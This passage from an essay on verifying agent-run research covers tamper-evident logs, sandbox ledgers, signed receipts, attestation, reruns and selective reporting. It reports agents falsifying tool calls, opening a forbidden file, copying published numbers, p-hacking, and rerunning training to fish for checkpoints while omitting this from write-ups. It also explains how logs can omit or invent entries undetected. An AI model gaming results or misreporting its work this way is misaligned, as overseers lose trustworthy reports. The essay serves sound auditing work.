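Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, describes similar limits and adds that a compromised logging program could replace a record with a harmless one before anchoring it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that if the audited party leaves an action out of the entries it submits, the signatures, the chain and the outside copies all remain valid, so they don't reveal the omission either.

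The chain would therefore also protect the 88.4% that somebody typed in for a seed the team never trained. Once the team had sent the journal a later hash covering that entry, the team couldn't remove or correct it without being noticed. This could help an investigator who later found that the computing centre had no record of the run.

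## Who writes the record

An anchored hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. If the only record of the classifier team's runs were a sealed log that the team wrote itself, an auditor would have only the team's word that the runs took place.

When an AI agent does the research, the harness, the software that runs the agent and calls its tools, usually writes the record. Keeping the record separate from the agent, as K-Dense BYOK does, helps protect it against a dishonest agent, but not against a faulty harness or a dishonest person running the harness.

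### Records with a single writer

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The model, which had to quote the file and line for each verdict, found none. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only a log that the framework itself wrote. A model from a second company also found no such record. People rechecked some of the study's other verdicts, but not this one.

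To test sealing, Dai and colleagues made one harness write false records of 28 runs. In half of them it left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model never wrote. The harness protected its log with a hash chain, which passed verification all 28 times because nobody changed the entries after they were written.

Records can also be incomplete without dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming agents, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, it left replies out of the record in 19 of 28 runs. Most of these omissions were unnoticeable because every sentence in the saved record was true and the record looked complete.

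Careful reading doesn't solve the problem either. Dai and colleagues made a copy of each of 115 records with one item removed, changed or added, and asked language models and people whether each record had been altered:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

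Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five genuine records. The same three models correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 74 to 91% of runs, so they understood the records well enough. The alterations were subtle, and cruder ones would presumably be easier to notice. A better model might catch more, but an omission may leave nothing in the record for a reader to find.

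### Why a valid log can be incomplete

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* explains why a stronger seal would not help. The argument has four premises:

1. The audited party writes its own records, may sign them, and can leave out an action.
2. An independent party accurately records whatever passes through its own system, and the audited party can't alter those records.
3. A rule for checking a claim uses only the available records, so it gives the same verdict whenever the records are the same.
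4. A sound rule never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one.

Suppose the classifier team claims to have reported every run of its new method, and the auditor has only the team's log. The team may have run five seeds and logged them all, or run twenty and logged only five. The entries, hashes, signatures and outside copies of the hashes could be identical in both cases, so by the third premise the verdict must be the same. "Supported" would be wrong if the team ran twenty seeds, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it ran five, so a sound rule must return "undecidable". Better signatures would not help, because the fifteen missing runs have no entries to sign.

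Refuting such a claim is much easier than supporting it. If the computing centre's list of jobs includes a sixth run of the new method, the claim is false, even if many other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor has to rule out every possible unreported run. That requires independent records from every computer the team could have used, so the centre's list is not enough if the team had access to even one computer elsewhere.

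Refuting a claim can also require a complete record when the evidence is a missing entry. The absence of a job for the fifth seed in the centre's logs shows that the team invented the 88.4% only if the seed could only have run there and the centre kept all its logs for that period. If the centre lost a week of those logs, the right verdict is again "undecidable".

The formal model also assumes that the audited party never records an action it didn't take. This is reasonable for an agent suspected of breaking a rule, since it gains little by inventing violations, but a research team can gain a lot by inventing a run. Without this assumption, the team's log is even weaker evidence, because it could be the same whether the team trained the fifth seed or made up its entry.

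### A ledger outside the harness

Somebody other than the audited party therefore has to write at least part of the record. The main ways to arrange this differ in whom a reader has to trust:

| Remedy | Whom a reader has to trust | What can still go unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| A ledger kept by the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent works | Whoever operates the sandbox | Work outside the sandbox |
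| A receipt signed by the service that received a call | The service, and whoever vouches for its signing key | Work that uses no such service |
| Attestation by trusted hardware | The chip maker, and whoever has physical access to the machine | Runs on other machines, and attested results that nobody published |

A harness has to call the model and act on files and programs, so Dai and colleagues recorded both in a sandbox ledger, using software that the harness could not control. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's own record. Anything only in the ledger was a possible omission, and anything only in the harness's record was a possible invention or change.

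This method found 64 of 66 alterations on 84 new runs, with comparison rules fixed in advance. It flagged nothing as false in the 84 unaltered records. It reported missing items in 15 of them, but these were real gaps that SWE-agent had left. On an earlier set, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the rules named beforehand. The researchers reduced the 37 to one by adding exceptions after seeing the records, so the 84 runs are the fairer test.

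Recording both kinds of traffic also helped when the harness gave false results to the model as well. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before sending it to the model, so the ledger's record of model traffic contained the false result too. But the ledger also had the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, which exposed the change in all 11 cases. In the classifier example, an agent could report to the model that the fifth seed reached 88.4%, but the ledger would show that no training program had started for it.

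If the research team operates the sandbox, the ledger is still the team's own account. For the 84 runs, Dai and colleagues also obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 calls, which matched the ledger exactly. These copies are a useful extra source because the team can't edit them, but they cover only what the model received and wrote.

### Entries that the ledger itself loses

Even an honest, independent record keeper can lose entries. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for monitoring groups of agents, numbers the entries on each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbers. This works only for monitored channels, and it doesn't reveal the loss of the newest entries, which leaves no gap.

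Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, measured this last problem in a service that decides whether an agent may make a tool call and logs each decision. In one configuration, the database confirmed an entry before saving it to disk. Over five runs, crashes erased the records of seven decisions the service had already sent out, and every hash chain still passed verification.

In the normal configuration, the service answers only after it has saved the entry. Shaw caused 13 kinds of failure over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, and no decision that reached a client was missing from the log. Saving the entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision, and one customer could make about 58 decisions per second on the test laptop. That would slow down a busy online service but hardly matter for an agent that trains models for hours. A research sandbox could likewise refuse to start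 a training run until it had saved an entry for that run, so that even a crashed or disappointing run would leave a record. But the entry would not prove that the training happened. In Shaw's test, 4,548 decisions reached the client after it had stopped waiting, so a recorded permission did not always lead to an action.

If several incomplete logs exist, their overlap can help estimate how much all of them missed. Biologists use a similar method to count animals. With two logs, the estimate is

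N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of actions in each log and m is the number in both. Suppose one log has 80 actions, another has 60, and 48 appear in both. Together they contain 92 different actions, but the estimated total is 100, so both logs probably missed about eight.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, estimated the number of agent actions on a system whose logging programs were repeatedly shut down and restarted. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their data. This accuracy depended on comparing the logs with the final state of the files and databases the agents had changed. With the logs alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

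The formula assumes that an action missing from one log is no more likely to be missing from the other. In a simulation, Theodoro made losses 20% more common for actions that left no trace in the final state, and the interval then contained the true number only 18.7% of the time. Nothing in the output revealed the problem. The method therefore works poorly against deliberate concealment, because people who hide a run will try to remove it from every log they can reach.

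### Receipts from the other side of a call

A service that an agent calls can also write part of the record. In the system that Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes, each call produces a receipt:

1. The agent sends its request with a digital pass that contains its owner's public encryption key.
2. The service carries out the request and writes a receipt with the time, the outcome, and hashes of the input and output.
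3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key and sends it to a public log.
4. The owner later looks up the receipts for that pass, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to send it to a public log. In research, a computing centre could sign a receipt for every training job. An organisation that keeps the test labels secret could also sign every score it calculates. The classifier team could then claim 88.4% only with a matching receipt.

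Whoever holds the signing key can forge a record. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent signs the receipts for tool calls. This prevents the language model from forging a receipt for a call that never happened, but it doesn't prevent the person who controls the software from doing so.

Receipts from outside services have gaps too. An agent that trains a model on its own machine gets no receipt because it calls no service. A service could sign a false receipt to help a client, and a public log could return only ten of twenty valid receipts. The biggest obstacle may be that services gain little from issuing receipts. Figuera puts current adoption at zero.

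### Attestation by trusted hardware

Attestation is a signed statement by a party or device that certain code ran on certain inputs and gave certain outputs. Some processors can produce such statements from a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In outline, the process is:

1. The processor calculates a hash of the code loaded into the enclave.
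2. The enclave runs the code and hashes the inputs and outputs.
3. The processor signs all these hashes with a key that never leaves it.
4. A reader checks the signature against the chip maker's public key, and compares the code's hash with that of the published code.

For the classifier, the statement would link one trained model, one test set and one scoring program to a result of 87.2%. Changing the result to 88.4% would invalidate the signature. But if the test set overlapped with the training data, the processor would still sign the inflated score.

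In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used this approach to test a small language model on three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining difference came from not using a GPU. They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, which contributed to a drop in accuracy on one benchmark from 58.9% to 51.4%.

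Attestation adds much less overhead on newer GPUs because they can be part of the protected environment. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of about 1 to 3% when running well-configured language models, and 10 to 13% when training on eight GPUs. Some standard software settings increased the slowdown when running models to 30 or 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field. They did not test the security or measure how long attestation itself takes.

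Many laboratories still have older GPUs without this protection. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) let an unprotected GPU do most of the training while an enclave on the main processor kept the model and recalculated randomly chosen steps. They wanted to prove that a company had added the random noise needed to protect people's data, which it might skip because noise makes the model worse. On language-model tasks, the checks added 4.4 to 14.9% overhead to training. Training entirely inside the enclave was 8 to 9.2 times slower than normal. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the data, can take more than 1,000 times as much computation as the training, even for small models.

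Random checks work best against frequent cheating. If the enclave checks a share p of all steps and somebody falsifies k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 5% of steps are checked at random, the chance of catching at least one falsified step is 92% when 50 are falsified but only 23% when five are. Ge and colleagues found that falsifying fewer than 50 steps gained a cheater little or nothing in the attacks they tried. This reasoning doesn't extend to the final test, where one false result is enough for a cheater to succeed, so the enclave would have to run the whole test itself.

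Physical access is another weakness. According to SecurityWeek, *TEE.fail* showed that someone with access to the machine can extract secret keys from protected environments on Intel and AMD processors and use them to undermine Nvidia's protection too. An attestation from a server in the team's own laboratory is therefore weaker evidence than one from a data centre the team can't enter.

Attestation doesn't ensure completeness either, since a team could attest twenty runs and publish only the best five. Schnabl and colleagues have the enclave send each result to a public log, which would make unreported runs easier to find. But whoever controls the enclave's network connection could presumably stop an unwelcome result from reaching the log.

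### When traceability earns a reward

Developers may want to train agents to produce traceable papers by rewarding them when every number in a paper matches a result file. Suppose an agent has written 88.4% in its paper but the file contains 87.9%. If the agent can edit the file, changing it earns the same reward as correcting the paper. Training could then make papers pass the check more often without making them more accurate.

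*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes a benchmark with this weakness, which read its score from a file the tested agent could write. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined transcripts from agents that wrongly believed a scorer would read them, and found falsified tool calls in about 7%. The cases they found were all small tests.

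In *Signed RL Environments*, Ghosh (2026) calculates rewards only from records that the agent can't write. Software outside the agent's reach signs each command and network request, and the checker ignores the agent's own transcript. Before releasing a task, Ghosh runs honest solutions, which must get full marks, and scripted attempts to cheat, which must get zero. There are 40 of these scripted cheats across the released tasks.

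In one task, the agent must write part of a small program and report whether the program's tests pass. One of the 17 tests fails for every correct solution because its data contradict the program's rules, so the truthful report is "failed". The checker compares the report with the signed result of the last test run and also reruns the tests. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in all 16 attempts. A much smaller model failed at the programming in all three attempts, but the signed record showed that its reports were honest.

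The outside record can also show how an agent reached a result. In a task about replacing a leaked credential, three Claude models opened a forbidden file in 11 of 24 attempts, usually while searching every file for leftover copies of the credential. The final result looked the same whether or not they opened the file, so checking only the result would have missed this. When the instructions explicitly ruled out such searches, the models opened the file in none of 24 attempts.

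These results come from ordinary models and scripted cheats. Ghosh did not train an agent against the checkers, which would have given it many more chances to find a weakness. The checkers also read only a few fixed lines of each report, while a research paper contains many kinds of claims. Even if the reward were based on a perfect outside record, an agent could earn it with a few easy runs and a short results section, much as Nguyen and Bagci's agents added fewer numbers when each one needed its own code.

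## Running the experiment again

Few published experiments have an independent record of what ran. But anyone with the code and data can check a reported result without relying on a record of the original run, by running the code again and comparing the results, as the auditors of ScientistOne and its rivals did. If the classifier team typed in 88.4% for a seed it never used, someone who trains with that seed will probably get a different number.

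Running the experiment again is called re-execution, and a result that comes out the same is computationally reproducible. Replication instead tests the same claim on new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 published claims (55.1%) held up in new studies. The other claims may have failed by chance or because they were too broad, even if the original teams reported their analyses perfectly, so re-execution is the more direct test for tracing a number.

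Re-execution can reveal a logged number that the code would never produce. It can't reveal invented data or a bug that returns the same wrong answer each time. It also fails if the program doesn't calculate the number. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* that a script may recreate a table by reading previously saved results. A script with 0.884 typed into it would also reproduce that number, so the checker has to read the code as well as run it.

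### How often published results come back

In 2011, the journal *Science* began requiring authors to supply their data and code on request. *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility* (2018) tested the policy on a random sample of 204 papers. It obtained the materials for 44% of them and estimated that 26% had reproducible findings. The researchers had to ask most authors for the materials, and according to *Replicability or reproducibility?*, about a quarter of those asked never replied. Others asked why the researchers wanted the materials, or made promises they didn't keep.

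Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, tested shared code on a much larger scale. A Jupyter notebook is a file that combines code with its output. They wrote a program that found notebooks linked to biomedical papers, installed the software each one listed, and ran it:

| Stage | Python notebooks |
|---|---|
| Came with a standard list of required software | 15,817 |
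| All the listed software installed | 10,388 |
| Ran without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave the same results as the original | 879 |

Only 8% of the notebooks whose software could be installed gave the same results as the original, but among those that ran, 73% did. Nobody tried to repair the notebooks that didn't run, so someone who took the time to fix them would have reproduced more results.

People did the work in a study of 600 social science papers from 2009 to 2018 by Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*. Authors had made data available for only 24% of the papers. For some others, the researchers could rebuild the dataset from its original sources. Of the 143 papers that Miske and colleagues assessed, 53.6% were exactly reproducible and 73.5% at least approximately so, meaning within 15% of the reported effect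 or 0.05 of the reported p-value. An accepted manuscript of the paper, whose totals differ slightly, shows how much the available materials mattered:

| Available materials | Exactly reproducible | At least approximately |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 75% | 88% |
| The authors' data only | 43% | 73% |
| Original sources only | 11% | 38% |

These rates are somewhat generous because, when several teams tried the same claim, the rules for combining their results favoured success. But a failure can also be the reanalyst's mistake, especially if they had to guess how the authors prepared the data.

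### Why reruns fail

Most failed reruns end before they produce a number. In Samuel and Mietchen's sample, 6,588 notebooks stopped because they needed software that was missing or wouldn't load. Another 1,249 couldn't find a file because the authors hadn't shared it or the code pointed to a folder on an author's own computer.

Code also disappears. *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen, 2026) reviewed 918 AI papers published from 2022 to 2024 and found that 6.72% of the links to code were already broken or led to an empty page.

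These failures are evidence of careless packaging, but they give little evidence about whether the reported numbers are right. The 324 notebooks that ran but gave different results are more interesting for tracing, though even those differences could have a harmless cause, such as a random draw.

### Data editors, certificates and conference checks

Some journals rerun the code before they publish a paper. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer et al., 2026) reports that at the *Economic Journal*, a team led by a data editor checks that the authors' code and data produce the results in the paper. CODECHECK is an independent scheme in which another researcher runs the code and publishes a certificate listing the outputs they could reproduce. The certificate is good evidence that the code worked for someone else at least once, but only for the listed outputs.

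Such checks are still uncommon but spreading. Of the 62 journals in Miske and colleagues' study, 3.2% ran them in 2018 and 19.4% did by mid-2025.

Computer science conferences have a similar practice called artifact review. EuroSys, a conference on computer systems, asks authors to connect each claim to an experiment and state the expected output. Dong and colleagues used AI agents for such a review at STAI-X 2026, where papers with unresolved problems could not appear in the proceedings. The review worked as follows:

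1. For each figure and table, the authors stated which command to run, how long it should take, how far the result might vary, and whether the shared materials could reproduce all of it.
2. An agent read the code and, where possible, ran it for up to 30 minutes per result.
3. A second agent checked the evidence and decided whether the authors needed to explain or fix anything.
4. A person approved each request before it went to the authors, and later decided whether their answer was good enough.

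The agents examined 133 figures and tables from 36 papers and got fresh output for 48. They asked for no action on 68 of the other 85, often because the authors had already disclosed the limitation. After human review, ten papers received a total of 20 requests about problems such as missing code and mismatches between code and paper. The reviewers eventually closed all 20.

This was clearly useful, but a reader could easily overestimate what a pass means. Nearly two thirds of the results produced no new output in the first round, and some remained unverified at the end. A public list of the results somebody had rerun would be more informative than a pass for the whole paper.

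### Why the same code can give different numbers

A rerun can differ from the original even if nobody made a mistake. The most familiar cause is a different seed, which is hard to avoid if the team didn't record the original seeds.

Even with a fixed seed, a rerun can give a different result, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can affect the rounded sum. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real computers keep many more digits, but they still round. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts, calculates them at the same time, and combines them in an order that can vary between runs. Each training step builds on the one before, so a tiny difference can grow into a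 visibly different classifier.

Software libraries change too. A new version may resize pictures differently or change a default setting, and the same line of code will then behave differently. If the experiment uses a language model over the internet, the company that runs the model can update it without changing its name, or withdraw it. Nobody can then repeat the original run, and the best remaining evidence is a saved copy of the model's answers.

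### When does 86.6 contradict 87.3?

Suppose somebody reruns the new method and gets a mean of 86.6% instead of 87.3%. Whether this contradicts the paper depends on what they reran.

If they trained with five new seeds, the new results should differ somewhat from the old ones. If the new results are as spread out as the old ones, the standard error of the difference is 0.56 points, the same as in the comparison with the baseline.

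The gap of 0.7 is about 1.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least this large about 25% of the time. At the usual 5% significance level, only a mean below 86.0 or above 88.6 would contradict the paper. With 50 seeds in each set, the standard error would shrink to 0.18, and a gap of 0.7 would clearly contradict the paper.

If they used the same five seeds, they can compare the results one by one, which is a much more sensitive test:

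| Seed | Reported | Rerun | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.1% | 85.5% | −0.6 |
| 2 | 86.9% | 86.1% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 87.2% | 86.6% | −0.6 |
| 4 | 87.9% | 87.1% | −0.8 |
| 5 | 88.4% | 87.7% | −0.7 |

All five results fell by nearly the same amount, so something systematic probably changed, such as a library version or a line of code. Rounding would push some results up and others down.

If they loaded the five saved classifiers and repeated the test without retraining, almost no randomness remains. Each picture is worth 0.1 points, so for the score to drop from 87.3 to 86.6, each classifier would have to get seven fewer pictures right on average. Rounding might change the answer on a borderline picture or two, but hardly on seven. So 86.6 does contradict 87.3, unless the test set or the scoring code has changed.

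A fixed tolerance is simpler but can be far too loose. Miske and colleagues' 15% margin was meant for effects in social science. Applied to an accuracy of 87.3%, it would allow anything above 74.2%. Kohler and colleagues counted how many results differed from the original by no more than 1.96 times the original's standard error. Here that would be about 0.8 points, so 86.6% would just pass. At STAI-X, authors stated their own tolerances before the check. This prevents arguments afterwards, but somebody has to reject tolerances that are too generous.

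A rerun can also be consistent with the reported number and still undermine the claim that the new method beats the baseline. A mean of 86.6 from new seeds is compatible with a reported 87.3, but it is below the baseline's 87.0.

### AI agents as reproducers

AI agents are now very good at rerunning working code. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported a best score of 51.1% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce papers from their code and data. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), agents scored between 82% and 100% on a corrected version of the benchmark.

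In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the code and data from 54 papers. Claude Code got 93.4% of 221 tasks right, and Codex got 62.1%. Much of the difference arose because Claude Code fixed every missing package and wrong folder it met, the kinds of problem that stopped most of Samuel and Mietchen's notebooks. Nearly all the tasks came from materials that had given identical results in three manual runs, so the scores measure the agents' skill and not the quality of published research.

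An agent that can see the reported number may copy it. Ten of the tasks in Alizadeh and colleagues' study were impossible because data or code was missing. Without the paper, both agents recognised this every time. With the paper, Claude Code's success on these tasks fell to 63.3%, because it tended to give the published number instead. Kohler and colleagues saw the same behaviour in early trials, so they removed all results from the materials before their agents started. Anyone using an agent to check the 87.3% should probably do the same, and compare the numbers only after the rerun.

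Kohler and colleagues also withheld the original code. Their agents had to write new code from a description of the method, using data from 48 papers that people had already reproduced. The best agent's results differed from the original results by at most 1.96 of the original standard errors more than 80% of the time. Many of the remaining errors arose because the papers hadn't described their methods fully.

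Reproducing machine learning papers is harder, because agents have to set up unfamiliar software and often train a model. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, chose one central result from each of 100 papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025. The best agent in each group reproduced:

- 41% when the authors had released code, data and the trained model
- 27% when the agent had to train the model itself
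- 15% when it also had to write the code

None of the four agents used one of the strongest models available in late 2026, so agents built on stronger models would probably score higher. Lack of computing time was rarely the problem, since failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average. A common mistake was to write the whole method without testing any part of it against the paper's numbers.

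An agent's failure to reproduce a result is therefore weak evidence against the paper. In the summer of 2026, 1,221 people used agents to test claims from 2,226 papers accepted at ICML, another large machine learning conference. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 266 papers were fully reproduced, but independent teams got conflicting results on 242. Dong and colleagues mention that the organisers had to withdraw one claim that a paper was wrong, because the rerun had compared running times in different units.

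Even repeated attempts by the same system can differ. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, ran their system twelve times on four papers. The runs differed in how closely they matched the original numbers and in the rules they used to accept a match. Researchers should set those rules beforehand, as Salunkhe and colleagues did.

### When a full rerun costs too much

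Salunkhe and colleagues limited each paper to 96 hours on an H100, a powerful graphics processor. At their price of $2 an hour, that costs $192. They stayed within the limit by choosing the cheapest experiment that still supported the paper's main claim. Training a large language model can take millions of H100 hours, which no reviewer can repeat.

A cheaper check repeats only the later stages. This depends on what the team saved, especially its checkpoints, which are copies of the model made during or after training:

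| What the checker repeats | What this can expose | What the checker still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | A result that the code doesn't produce | The data |
| Testing, with the saved classifiers | A false test score | How the team trained the classifiers |
| Scoring, with the saved answers | A mistake in scoring or averaging | That the classifiers gave these answers |

The last option takes very little work. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, propose that authors submit their logs, their models' saved answers and the scoring code with each paper. Five experienced reviewers needed about 5 minutes to check a short scoring script and 45 minutes to an hour for a longer one. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that authors could forge the answers. To fake 88.4%, the team would only have to write a file in which 884 of the 1,000 labels are correct.

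Forging a saved classifier is harder, because it has to label the pictures correctly when somebody else runs it. The team could still cheat by training it on the test pictures. To check for this, a reviewer could pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them, and see whether the result is close to the second one. The match won't always be exact, because of rounding differences. This check takes a small fraction of the computation needed for the full training.

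Another way to save money is to rerun only some of the results, chosen at random, much as Ge and colleagues' enclave rechecked random training steps. If a fraction f of the results are false, the chance that k reruns find at least one false result is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

| Share of false results | 10 reruns | 50 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 4% | 34% | 87% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

The middle row matches the error rate that Nguyen and Bagci found among numbers their agents had added. Ten reruns would usually miss errors that rare, but would probably catch at least one false result in a paper where one in five was false.

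The formula assumes that there are many more results than reruns. If a paper has only 100 results and four are false, rerunning 50 different results has a 94% chance of finding at least one false result, not 87%. The formula also assumes that a rerun always exposes a false result. If the tolerance is so wide that half of the false results pass, the 87% falls to 64%. But a narrower tolerance can make correct results fail by chance. If 5% of them do, 50 reruns will flag two or three correct results.

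The reviewer also has to choose the sample at random, and only after the authors have submitted everything, or the authors could correct just those results. A random sample of ten results out of 100 would miss a false headline result 90% of the time, so it makes sense to rerun the headline result every time and sample the rest. Reviewers with a limit of 30 minutes per result can't check experiments that take longer to rerun, so false numbers from those experiments are the least likely to be caught.

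## Selective reporting of real runs

A rerun can confirm a result that a team published only because it was lucky. If the classifier team trained with twenty seeds and reported the best run, anyone who repeats that seed with the same software should get nearly the same accuracy. The result is traceable and reproducible, but it isn't representative of all the runs that bear on the claim.

### The best of twenty equal runs

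Suppose the new training method does nothing at all, because someone misspelt a setting and the program ignores it. The new method and the baseline are then the same program, with a true mean of 87.0% and a standard deviation of 0.89 points. If the team runs it n times and reports the best result, the expected value is

E[best of n] = μ + cₙσ

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation and cₙ depends only on the number of runs. To find cₙ, let Φ(x) be the chance that one run lands less than x standard deviations above the mean. The chance that all n runs do so is Φ(x)ⁿ, and cₙ is the mean of that distribution. For independent runs with normally distributed results:

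| Runs | cₙ | Expected best result | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 87.0% | None |
| 5 | 1.16 | 88.0% | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 88.4% | 1.4 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 88.7% | 1.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 89.2% | 2.2 points |

A single run of this useless method has a 13% chance of beating the baseline's mean by a full point. With twenty runs, the chance that at least one does is 94%. Most of the inflation comes from the first few runs, so a team can mislead readers without hiding hundreds of them.

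Reporting the best five of twenty runs as "five seeds" is harder to spot. Dropping the low results would make the method look more consistent as well as better, with a mean of about 88.1% and a standard deviation of only about 0.45 points. Compared with five ordinary baseline runs, the method would lead by about 2.4 standard errors, close to the usual threshold for significance.

The table overstates the effect when runs are related. For example, ten checkpoints from the end of one training run tend to have similar scores, so picking the best of them raises the reported score less than picking the best of ten separate training runs.

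### Metrics, datasets, baselines and stopping times

A team that trains each method only once can still have many results to choose from. Four datasets and five metrics give twenty comparisons. If each has an independent 5% chance of a falsely favourable result, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The real figure would be lower, since metrics calculated from the same answers tend to agree.

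A team can also give its own method an advantage by tuning the baseline less. If it tries twenty settings for its own method and uses the baseline's default, it is comparing the best of twenty results with a single result. The team may not think of this as selection, because it never threw away a result it meant to publish.

The team could also add seeds in batches, test for significance after each batch and stop as soon as the result is favourable. With five such tests at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive is about 14%.

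Analysts of social data have even more freedom, since they choose which people to exclude and which factors to adjust for. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave AI agents different personas and had them analyse the same data. The agents often reached opposing conclusions that matched their personas' beliefs. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had already analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between the estimates of teams with different ideologies. Judged individually, 86% of the agents' reports passed an AI review of their methods, and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts. Someone who wanted a particular answer could therefore commission many defensible analyses and publish only the one that gave it.

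### InnovationEval

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which the research group Epoch AI found agents selecting among runs. The models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way to train an existing language model further. Epoch AI compared their results with the gain from a recent human method that neither model had seen.

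Both agents struggled to make progress and began to repeat nearly identical training runs. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' summary, the agents then submitted the best result for each dataset. Such a submission can combine scores from several runs, so there may be no single trained model that achieved all of them.

The transcripts show that both agents knew the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's write-up didn't mention them at all.

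Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI counted only the part of the method within the task's scope and compared scores at similar training times, the figure was 15%. The drop therefore doesn't measure the effect of selection alone. Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents cheated on purpose, were confused or behaved incoherently.

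Agents don't always report runs selectively. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined every model call and all the code behind two agent-written papers and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative results, though some collaborators on the study thought that settling early on a negative result was itself a kind of shortcut. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents report selectively.

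*Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that frontier agents refused to select results in one setting, but the same agents p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another, meaning that they searched for an analysis with a significant result. An agent's refusal in one project is therefore poor evidence that it will refuse in the next.

### Swapping the test scores

Selection can also be part of a research system's design. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested this in Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, which both try several experiments and use a language model to choose the most promising one. A sound choice would use validation data, which researchers set aside for comparing candidates, and leave the test data for one final measurement.

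Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects. In the original version, the candidate with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score, and so on down to the worst. In the altered version, they reversed the test scores and left everything else alone. Each system chose 200 times from each version:

| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
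|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

When the worst candidate had the best test score, AI Scientist-v2 picked it almost half the time. A system that ignored the test scores would have chosen the same way in both versions, so this is strong evidence that they drive the choice. The experiment doesn't measure how much test scores inflate the results in finished papers, and the systems ran on models that are now old.

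When the task description included the best known score on each dataset, AI Scientist-v2 chose 47.1% of its datasets from the easiest fifth, compared with 18.0% without those scores. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were. Neither system systematically chose the more flattering of two metrics, but the order of the metrics in the instructions affected which ones Agent Laboratory reported.

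### Private variants on a public leaderboard

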